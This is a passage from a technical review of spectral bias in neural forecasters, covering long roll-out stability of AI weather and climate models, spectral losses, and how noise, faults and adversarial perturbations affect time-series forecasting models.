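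Eigenvalues close to 1 did not guarantee stability. Over 100,000 steps, several MLPs with such eigenvalues drifted away because each step added too much error. A stable roll-out needs both small new errors and little amplification of earlier ones.

The paper also presents the largest eigenvalue as a guide to spectral bias, with smaller values accompanying better fine-scale spectra. It bases this claim on one pair of models, and the two regularised networks in the table above contradict it, since the MLP has the smaller eigenvalue but the worse spectrum.

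### The binned spectral power loss

Another way to protect fine scales is to compare energies. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, compute their loss as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the predicted and true fields across space.
2. Square the amplitudes to get the energy of each wave.
3. Group waves of similar wavenumber into bins and average the energy in each bin.
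4. For each bin, compute (1 − (E_pred + c) / (E_true + c))², where c is a small constant that stops nearly empty bins from dominating.
5. Average over the bins, multiply by a chosen weight and add the ordinary squared error.

If c is zero, a forecast that reproduces the ripple at half its amplitude has a quarter of the ripple's energy, which gives a penalty of 0.56. A daily swing at half its amplitude gets the same penalty, although the swing has a hundred times the ripple's energy. Omitting a wave gives a penalty of 1, while doubling its amplitude gives a penalty of 9, so the loss penalizes surplus energy much more than missing energy.

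The ratio ignores phase, so the squared error has to stay in the loss. The ratio also can't restore a component that is absent from the forecast, because the gradient of the energy term is proportional to the forecast's own amplitude and is zero when that amplitude is zero.

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Chakraborty and colleagues trained an LSTM with different values of c:

| Training loss | Forecast error over 100 steps | Relative error of the spectrum |
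|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.211 | 2,283 |
| With energy term, c = 10⁻⁶ | 0.131 | 1,081 |
| With energy term, c = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.146 | 1.6 |
| With energy term, c = 0 | 0.163 | 0.36 |

The model with the lowest forecast error had a poor spectrum. Its error was somewhat lower than that of the model with the best spectrum, but the errors have standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.17, so their order is uncertain. It is clearer that a badly wrong spectrum is not enough to cause a blow-up, because the LSTM trained on squared error alone remained stable in long roll-outs even though its spectrum was wrong by a factor of thousands.

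The new loss did best on two-dimensional turbulence. A convolutional network trained on squared error became unstable. With the new loss, it stayed stable and kept a realistic spectrum for 900 steps, but its forecasts did not correlate significantly better with the true flow. Two rival models that learn a continuous rate of change also stayed stable despite losing the fine structures altogether, so stability in this test did not require correct fine scales.

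The gains were smaller elsewhere. In three-dimensional turbulence, a network with 90 million parameters showed little spectral bias even when trained with squared error. This is hard to reconcile with Chattopadhyay and colleagues' view that extra capacity cannot reduce the bias. The new loss sharpened the finest scales over 30 steps. For the flow behind an aircraft wing, it improved the spectrum only marginally.

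### Smoothing that keeps a roll-out stable

If missing fine scales were the main danger, the smoothest weather models should fail first. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, found something closer to the opposite. They ran eight models for two years and recorded when each one failed. These are the results for temperature two metres above the ground, in days:

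| Model | Architecture | Too much energy below 400 km | Blow-up | Loss of the seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Transformer | Never | Never | Never |
| SFNO | Fourier neural operator | Never | Never | Never |
| DLESyM | Convolutional and recurrent | Never | Never | Never |
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer | Never | Never | 126 |
| AIFS | Graph Transformer | 226 | 268 | 516 |
| GraphCast | Graph network | 37 | 370 | 156 |
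| FourCastNet | Fourier neural operator | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| FuXi | Transformer | 12 | 5 | 109 |

The four models that became unstable all developed too much fine-scale energy. In GraphCast and AIFS, the surplus appeared at fine scales first and then spread to larger ones, much as the mechanism predicts. GraphCast's five-day forecasts, however, are too smooth, so the same model can lose fine detail over days and produce too much of it over months.

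Lehmann and colleagues then added strong random noise to the starting weather. Aurora and SFNO gradually filtered it out and returned to realistic weather, while GraphCast's error grew exponentially. The 0.95 row of the first table illustrates how this filtering works, since a model that weakens fine variation also weakens its own fine-scale errors. This can also do serious harm, as in Pangu-Weather, which removed much of the noise but settled into unrealistic fields. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in models that clean their own output, where the chosen noise level sets the balance between following the true sequence of events and staying stable.

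A model can accumulate surplus energy without blowing up. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, SFNO exceeded the limit after 142 days and DLESyM after 14, but both completed the two years. Lehmann and colleagues also trained two small versions of Aurora at 25 km resolution, one with 6-hour steps and one with 24-hour steps. Both accumulated too much fine-scale energy, but neither blew up in four years.

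Their retraining experiments are the best evidence on causes in weather models, because each experiment changed only one design choice. SFNO did not blow up when its internal high-frequency cut-off was raised to the maximum, although researchers had credited its stability to that cut-off. A small version of Aurora blew up after 72 days when trained to predict the change in the weather instead of the new state, but the same switch improved SFNO. Predicting the change is essentially the Euler integrator that worked so well on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, so the success on that equation does not carry over directly to weather models, whose six-hour steps are far longer relative to the finest motions they represent.

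### Failures at slow frequencies

Some roll-outs go wrong in their slowest and strongest components. Pangu-Weather lost the seasonal cycle, probably because it does not receive the date as an input. When Lehmann and colleagues removed the date from a small Aurora model, it also settled into a stable state without seasons. Removing certain skip connections from the same model raised its validation error by only 11%, but the seasonal cycle in temperature failed after eight days.

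A model can predict the size of an oscillation correctly but get its timing wrong. Samanta and Behera (2026), in *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, studied the regular swirls behind a cylinder in a stream, using an LSTM to step a compressed version of the flow forward. The predicted oscillation was within 0.15% of the right size but ran slightly fast or slow. This timing error accounted for 97 to 98% of the roll-out error, nearly all of it at the main frequency of the flow. A loss on the energy spectrum could not penalize such an error, because the energy was right.

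Another explanation is the loop described in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026), in which an error makes the next input unlike the training data, the model does worse on that input, and the following input is even less like the training data. The paper's measurements show predicted weather moving steadily further from real weather during a roll-out. This explanation is compatible with spectral bias, since a wrong fine-scale spectrum is one way an input can differ from the training data. An error at any other scale could also start the loop.

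### Simulations of several decades

Long runs are no longer rare. Lehmann and colleagues cite runs of up to 1,000 years with ACE2, a climate model with a resolution of about 110 km. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) notes that the version of ACE2 trained on historical weather uses a mean squared error loss, so the smoothing that this loss encourages does not rule out stability. Lehmann and colleagues also cite NeuralGCM, which combines a physics solver with a neural network and completed 40 years from 22 of 37 starting points.

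*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared how well eight AI models simulated the climate from 1979 to 2024. The models reproduced it about as well as a conventional climate model, although some underestimated the warming trend. All of them received observed sea surface temperatures throughout, which keeps pulling a simulation back towards the real climate. Models that draw weather states from a learned distribution without stepping forward in time were also eligible. In simulations with the sea 2 or 4 °C warmer, the models' predictions diverged from one another.

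Developers cannot choose a model for such runs by its short-range score. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that a lower error over a few days does not guarantee a more accurate simulated climate. Lehmann and colleagues found that, within individual training runs, the six-hour or one-day error fell steadily while the error in the seasonal cycle jumped up and down from one saved version of the model to the next.

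## Which disturbances of the input damage a forecast most

In a roll-out, the errors in a model's input come from its own forecasts. Errors can also come from outside, through a noisy sensor, a failed meter or deliberate tampering. Researchers disagree about whether spectral bias helps or harms a forecaster in these cases. *RouteTS* credits the smoothing of simple linear models with suppressing noise, which would make the bias a protection. But the bias could also do harm, because a forecaster that relies on a few slow components may fail when something disturbs them. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that the bias is a weakness an attacker can use.

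### Gain in a linear forecaster

Both claims are about a model's gain at each frequency of its input. For a linear forecaster with weights W, adding a disturbance d to the window x changes the forecast by

W(x + d) − Wx = Wd.

The change is the same for every window. If the disturbance is random, has zero mean and is independent of the series, the expected squared error rises by the expected value of |Wd|².

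The equation that gave the order of learning also gives the gain. For a pattern q with variance λ, starting weights W₀ and best weights W*, the response after training for a time t is

Wq = W*q + exp(−λt)(W₀ − W*)q.

If the pattern has a lot of energy, the second term vanishes and training determines the response. If λ is close to zero, the exponential stays close to 1, so the forecaster still responds as it did with its random starting weights.

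Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, changes this. If it removes a share μ of the weights per unit of training time, the response tends towards

λ / (λ + μ) · W*q,

and what is left of the starting response fades as exp(−(λ + μ)t). Unused patterns then lose their response, but weak useful ones lose part of theirs too.

A linear forecaster can therefore be sensitive to slow disturbances because it uses slow components, and to fast ones because training never removed its random starting response to them. This conclusion is derived for a linear model trained by gradient descent, not measured on a deep network. The leftover random response matters only for components with very little energy in the data. By the earlier estimate for the Electricity data, ten epochs are enough to learn the response to any component with more than about 1/700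 of the strongest one's energy. For a component with 1/7,000 of the strongest one's energy, the model would keep about three quarters of its random starting response.

### Four forecasters that are perfect on clean data

The invented load series shows how much the gain can vary between equally accurate models. With the average subtracted, each of these linear rules forecasts any of the next 24 hours exactly:

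| Rule | Squared error added by white noise of variance 1 MW² | Largest change from errors of up to 1 MW in every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the value from 24 hours earlier | 1.00 MW² | 1.0 MW |
| Average the same hour over the last four days | 0.25 MW² | 1.0 MW |
| Respond only to the swing and the ripple | 0.04 MW² | 1.6 MW |
| The same, plus leftover random starting weights | 0.36 MW² | about 5 MW |

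White noise is independent from hour to hour and has, on average, equal energy at every frequency. The error it adds is the sum of the squared weights. The last column is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the largest forecast error an opponent could cause by choosing the sign of the input error in each hour. The leftover weights in the fourth rule are random numbers between −1/√96 and 1/√96, a common default for a layer with 96 inputs.

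The third rule supports both claims. It has nonzero gain at only two frequencies, so it passes 24 times less white noise than copying does. But it uses all 96 readings, so a disturbance shaped like the swing and the ripple moves its forecast further than any disturbance of the same size could move a copied value.

The leftover weights in the fourth rule contribute nothing useful to the forecast and make it worse on both counts. They turn a wave at an unused frequency into an irregular response about 58% of the wave's size. A jagged disturbance with energy across the whole spectrum damages this rule's forecast most.

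A model that produces smooth forecasts can also be highly sensitive to fast noise in its input. The simplest forecast, for example, repeats the latest value over the whole horizon. Its output is a flat line, but an error of 1 MW in the last reading shifts the forecast for every hour by 1 MW.

### White noise on solar power data

*RouteTS* tests forecasters by adding white noise to their input windows, at up to 0.8 times the data's standard deviation. The forecaster of the same name separates the strongest frequencies from the rest and handles the two parts with different networks. On Solar, a record of output from 137 solar plants, its mean squared error rose from 0.186 without noise to 0.324 at the highest noise level. For PhaseFormer, a Transformer that groups time steps by their position in the cycle, the error rose from 0.192 to 0.853.

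If the series has a variance of 1, the strongest noise has a variance of 0.64. PhaseFormer's error rose by 1.03 times the noise variance, about as much as the linear calculation gives for the copying rule. RouteTS's error rose by 0.22 times the noise variance, close to the figure for averaging four days. The two models were almost equally accurate on clean data, so their clean accuracy did not predict this difference.

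The model's learned weights, rather than its division of the spectrum, must explain most of its robustness to noise. The added noise is white, so a quarter of it lies in the slowest quarter of the spectrum, although the paper describes it as high-frequency. The model's design does not filter out the rest, although the paper calls the model an adaptive low-pass filter. On Solar, the model sends one of the window's 169 frequencies to a linear layer and the other 168 to an MLP, so nearly all the noise reaches the MLP. On ETTm2, it sends every frequency to the linear layer, yet at the highest noise level its error was still lower than FBM's (0.184 against 0.236).

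FBM's forecasts on Solar were very smooth, yet on ETTm2 noise harmed FBM more than it harmed RouteTS. This fits poorly with the view that smoothness protects against noise. The paper does not state whether the models were trained on noisy windows or given them only in testing.

### Noise in the training data

That question matters because training on noisy windows changes the gain. White noise of variance s² adds s² to the variance of every pattern in the window, so the best response to a pattern becomes

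λ / (λ + s²) · W*q.

The formula is the same as for weight decay. A forecaster trained on noisy data learns to ignore frequencies that contain only noise. Training on clean data does not encourage this.

The two October 2025 benchmarks that compared forecasters on clean signals also ran noisy versions, and both appear to have added the noise to the training data. They therefore test how well a model finds a signal in noise, not how much a sudden disturbance harms the forecasts of a model trained on clean data.

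Tan and colleagues compared each forecast with the clean signal underneath the noise. The columns give mean squared errors at a horizon of 96 steps, by the ratio of noise variance to signal variance:

| Model | No noise | One tenth | Equal | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PaiFilter | 0.000002 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| iTransformer | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
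| DLinear | 0.0008 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| PatchTST | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.082 |
| N-HiTS | 0.00004 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 1.222 |

In the last column, the signal has a variance of about 0.10, which is the error a model would get by forecasting a flat line. PatchTST's error is about 80% of that, and TimesNet's is about 25%. The error of N-HiTS, an MLP, is 12 times the variance, so its forecasts must consist largely of noise.

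An MLP is by far the worst model in Tan and colleagues' table, and iTransformer does better than the linear model DLinear at every noise level shown. The table therefore does not support their conclusion that Transformers suffer most as noise increases.

PaiFilter's result shows that a model can resist noise without discarding all high frequencies. Its learned filter can keep the one high frequency that contains a regular wave and suppress those near it, whereas smoothing would weaken them all. This depends on the noise being present in the training data.

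Janssen and colleagues tested five kinds of noise on four models:

- White noise is independent at each step.
- Brownian noise is the running total of white noise, so it wanders slowly.
- Impulse noise consists of occasional bumps.
- Trend noise is white noise multiplied by the trend.
- Seasonal noise is white noise multiplied by the seasonal cycle.

When signal and noise had equal power, Brownian noise did the most damage to all four models. It is also the noise with the most energy at low frequencies, so slow disturbances seem to be the most harmful.

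The scoring provides a simpler explanation. For a random walk as long as these series, only about 0.3% of the variance lies within a typical 96-step window, so the noise there is nearly a constant offset. The models were trained on noisy futures, in which the offset continued, but Janssen and colleagues scored them against the clean signal, which has no offset. Even a forecaster that had learned its task perfectly would therefore have an error about as large as the variance of the noise. White noise doesn't cause this problem, because the best forecast of it is zero whether the target is noisy or clean.

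Their other comparisons suggest that the damage depends on more than frequency. Trend noise and seasonal noise both have flat spectra on average, like white noise, and differ only in when they are strong. But S-Mamba was more sensitive to trend noise, and iTransformer to seasonal noise.

Fast signals were also no harder to recover. With white noise at a hundredth of the signal's power, Autoformer's error on sine waves was 0.21 lower for cycles of just over two hours than for cycles of about a day. The other models did about equally well on both. Sun and colleagues describe high-frequency signals as highly susceptible to noise, which is true of most real series because their fast components are weak. White noise would obscure a weak slow component just as easily.

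### Outliers and faults

An isolated outlier is a spike, so it disturbs all frequencies equally. Tan and colleagues added outliers to up to 10% of the values in a series and, in other tests, added longer pulses. On average across these tests, N-BEATS and TimeKAN lost almost no accuracy, TimeMixer's error rose by about 5%, TSMixer's error rose by 342%, and N-HiTS failed completely.

Useless spikes harmed TSMixer more than TimeMixer. In an earlier test with predictable spikes, TSMixer had reproduced them correctly, while TimeMixer had made them far too small. We would expect this pattern if restoring fast components lets noise in, but this is only one pair of models, and they differ in many ways. The percentages also depend on how small each model's error was on clean input.

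*TS-Fault* (2026) covers larger faults, which alter the structure of the input, such as its periodicity or how its channels move together. Of the 21 models tested, the three foundation models (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai) were among the most accurate on clean data, with squared errors between 0.52 and 0.68. Under faults, they had the three highest average errors, between 153 and 166. If the data have unit variance, as the clean errors suggest, these forecasts were typically off by more than 12 standard deviations.

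The paper suggests that pretrained models rely on strong assumptions of smoothness and regular cycles, which amplify the error when a fault violates them. This is close to the claim that spectral bias makes a forecaster vulnerable to faults, but the benchmark did not vary the models' assumptions about smoothness. A fault that changes the periodicity would mislead even a model that reproduced every frequency perfectly.

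### Disturbances chosen to do harm

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the forecast as wrong as possible. Much of the research on these perturbations concerns image classifiers. Its results apply only loosely to forecasting, because a classifier changes its answer only when the input crosses a boundary between classes, whereas a forecast shifts a little with almost any change to the input.

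Feng and colleagues attacked PatchTST and DLinear on six datasets and measured how close they could bring each forecast to a chosen target. On ETTm1, an attack that ignored frequency reduced the mean absolute distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target from 0.358 to 0.210. An attack that also compared spectra reduced the distance to 0.198, so the spectral comparison accounted for only about 8% of the total reduction.

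These numbers are hard to interpret as damage because of the choice of target. The target appears to be the true future with each value raised by a tenth of its size, since the clean forecasts started much too far from it to have been its basis. A forecast that moves towards such a target probably becomes more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that someone who knows the future can steer these models, but not which disturbances harm them most.

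*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured damage more directly, using two attacks on six foundation models and eight datasets. One attack used the model's gradients, and the other used only the forecasts it returned when queried. The table gives the increase in absolute error as a multiple of the error on clean inputs, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range covers the eight datasets.

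| Model | Patches | Training loss | Attack with gradients | Attack with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Yes | Squared error | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| UniTS | Yes | Squared error | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | Yes | Likelihood | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Time-MoE | No | Huber | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| Chronos | No | Cross-entropy | Not possible | 0.05 to 1.11 |
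| TabPFN-TS | No | Cross-entropy | Not possible | 0.52 to 2.50 |

(The Huber loss is squared error for small misses and absolute error for large ones.)

The averages in the table include large perturbations, although Zhang and colleagues call even minimal ones harmful. They limit each change in proportion to the variance of the window. For a series with unit variance, the highest setting allows every value to move by up to one standard deviation.

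Time-MoE's apparent resistance to the first attack is also misleading. On all eight datasets, the attack that used only queries did more damage than the one that used gradients, although gradients contain more information. This is probably because the model switches between sub-networks, which makes its gradients a poor guide for the attacker, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, report that small changes to the input also degrade forecasters built on language models. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that most attacks treat each window separately. With a lookback of 96 steps, the same reading appears in up to 96 windows, and an attack may give it a different false value in each. Such an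 attack could not be carried out on a stored record, which holds only one value per reading. Su and colleagues required one false value per reading and could still mislead four forecasting models on three datasets.

### The search for the most sensitive band

None of this evidence identifies a single frequency band to which forecasters in general are most sensitive. *TSFAdv*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, comes closest in its aim. According to its abstract, it analyses how models respond to changes in the size and phase of different frequency components, and uses this analysis to guide an attack on seven architectures. The abstract reports median improvements of 38.78% on dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for shifts in timing, and 26.47% on a measure of slope error. These appear to be gains over earlier attacks, not increases over the error of a clean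 forecast. The summary for lay readers describes the models as particularly sensitive to certain frequency patterns, but neither the summary nor the abstract identifies those patterns.

Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of disturbances in their query-based attack. Wavelets, which are brief waves, did the most damage, followed by changes to single time steps and then low-frequency cosine waves. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that slow disturbances are the most dangerous.

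But this attack took more steps for sets that contained more disturbances, and the total size of the change grows with the number of steps, so a set restricted to slow waves would have had a smaller total change. It is also unclear which frequencies the slow-wave set contained. The paper uses one symbol for both the share of frequencies kept and the share of readings altered, and that symbol was 1 in this comparison. If that value applied to the share of frequencies, the set contained every frequency.

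Their clearest result is that the most sensitive readings were consistently those close to the start of the forecast, as they would be in a model that relies heavily on the latest value. A change confined to the last few input steps has energy across most of the spectrum, so an analysis by frequency would spread this sensitivity over many bands.

When an attacker could alter half the readings, extending the input history from 128 to 512 steps raised the forecast error more than sevenfold. Leftover random weights in a linear layer would only double it.

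Some changes to the forecast were also easier to produce than others. A gradient-based attack on TimesFM closed 78 to 80% of the distance to a forecast with an added drift, but only 27 to 29% of the distance to one that differed in a single quarter of the horizon. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' smoothing makes local changes hard to produce. This fits a bias towards slowly varying output, but the comparison is uneven because the second target matches the clean forecast over three quarters of the horizon. The clean forecast therefore starts out close to the target, and any side effect in those three quarters sharply reduces the percentage closed.

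### Whether spectral bias is the cause

None of these studies shows that spectral bias causes the vulnerability, because none changes the bias and measures the sensitivity again. Feng and colleagues rely on earlier work for the existence of the bias, and their main experiments compare attacks rather than models with different amounts of bias.

The comparison of foundation models gives some indirect evidence against a simple causal link between the sources of smooth forecasts and vulnerability to attack. TimesFM and UniTS both read the series in patches and train on squared error, which are two proposed sources of smooth forecasts. Yet of the six models, TimesFM was the most vulnerable to the query-based attack and UniTS the least. Zhang and colleagues attribute UniTS's result to its training on several tasks at once, but they did not test the effect of that training separately.

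The weather models give a similar warning, since GraphCast smooths its five-day forecasts too much and yet amplified noise that Aurora filtered out.

Chronos-Bolt would suit a direct test because its 16-step version is more biased than its one-step version. A researcher could add a weak wave to the input of each, vary the wave's frequency at a fixed amplitude, and record how far the forecast moves and at which frequencies. The 16-step version's forecast should move less than the one-step version's under a fast wave if the bias protects the model, and more under a slow wave if the bias exposes it. Because a steady wave gives each reading a single value, the test would also meet Su and colleagues' condition.

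### Filtering the input

The obvious defence against fast noise is a low-pass filter in front of the model. For the copying rule, a filter that keeps only the slowest quarter of the frequencies in the load series removes three quarters of the variance of any white noise, but it also removes the ripple, and losing the ripple adds 2 MW² of error. The filter therefore reduces the total error only if the noise variance is above about 2.7 MW². A filter that also keeps the ripple's frequency avoids most of the added error, but someone has to know, or the model has to learn, which frequencies to keep.

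Some models also turn fast variation into slow variation. If a model keeps only every fourth hourly value, the 3-hour ripple appears in the remaining values as a 12-hour wave. Fast noise likewise ends up among the slow components. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) proposes TimeFT, a forecaster that separates the frequency bands with sharp filters before dropping values from any of them, so fast noise stays in the fast band.

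The paper reports that Gaussian noise in the ETTm1 data increases error less with its way of forming tokens than with others. Its claim that the slow band is completely immune to noise holds only for fast noise. White noise also has slow components, and a filter that passes the slow signal passes them too.

No filter can remove much of a slow disturbance that looks like the signal. Suppose the daily swing has a variance of 200 MW² and the error in it has a variance of 2 MW². The best gain for the swing is then 200/202, or about 0.99, which removes only about 2% of the error's energy. To do better, the forecaster needs other information, such as a second meter.

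### Training on disturbed inputs

Adversarial training adds harmful disturbances to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. *SIFT* (2026) applies it when adapting foundation models to new series, and argues that a large model overfits when the new data vary in only a few ways, which makes it highly sensitive to small changes. Similarly, in the linear derivation, data with few patterns leave most of the weights' responses undetermined.

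SIFT first divides the model's internal representation into parts to decide where a disturbance may act without changing the meaning of the series. It then looks for the disturbances to which the model is most sensitive and trains the model on them. Unlike plain noise, these disturbances are concentrated in the few directions where the gain is highest. The protection still depends on which disturbances are chosen for training, and *TSFAdv* describes existing defences in its abstract as ineffective against changes made in the frequency domain.

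### The price of restoring fast components

Any remedy that makes a forecaster respond to a fast component also makes it respond to noise at the same frequency. How much this costs depends on how selective the remedy is. Suppose the load readings contain white noise with a variance of 50 MW², and the model has no gain in the upper half of the spectrum:

| Frequencies restored to full gain | Error removed | Noise let in |
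|---|---|---|
| The ripple's only | 2 MW² | 1 MW² |
| The whole upper half | 2 MW² | 25 MW² |

A model trained on data with the same noise it will receive in use can learn the right compromise. The danger is greater for a model that trains on clean or corrected data and then receives raw sensor readings. Remedies that amplify whole frequency bands need particular care. Fredformer's normalisation, for instance, would make a band of pure noise as strong as the band that contains the daily cycle.

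*RouteTS* also warns that models which keep more fast components amplify noise. As evidence, it reports that accuracy on Traffic and Solar fell when more than one frequency went to the linear layer. But the model had already been processing the extra frequencies in its MLP, so the result shows that the MLP handled them better than the linear layer did. A test of the warning would have to compare a model that receives the fast components with one that does not, at increasing levels of input noise.
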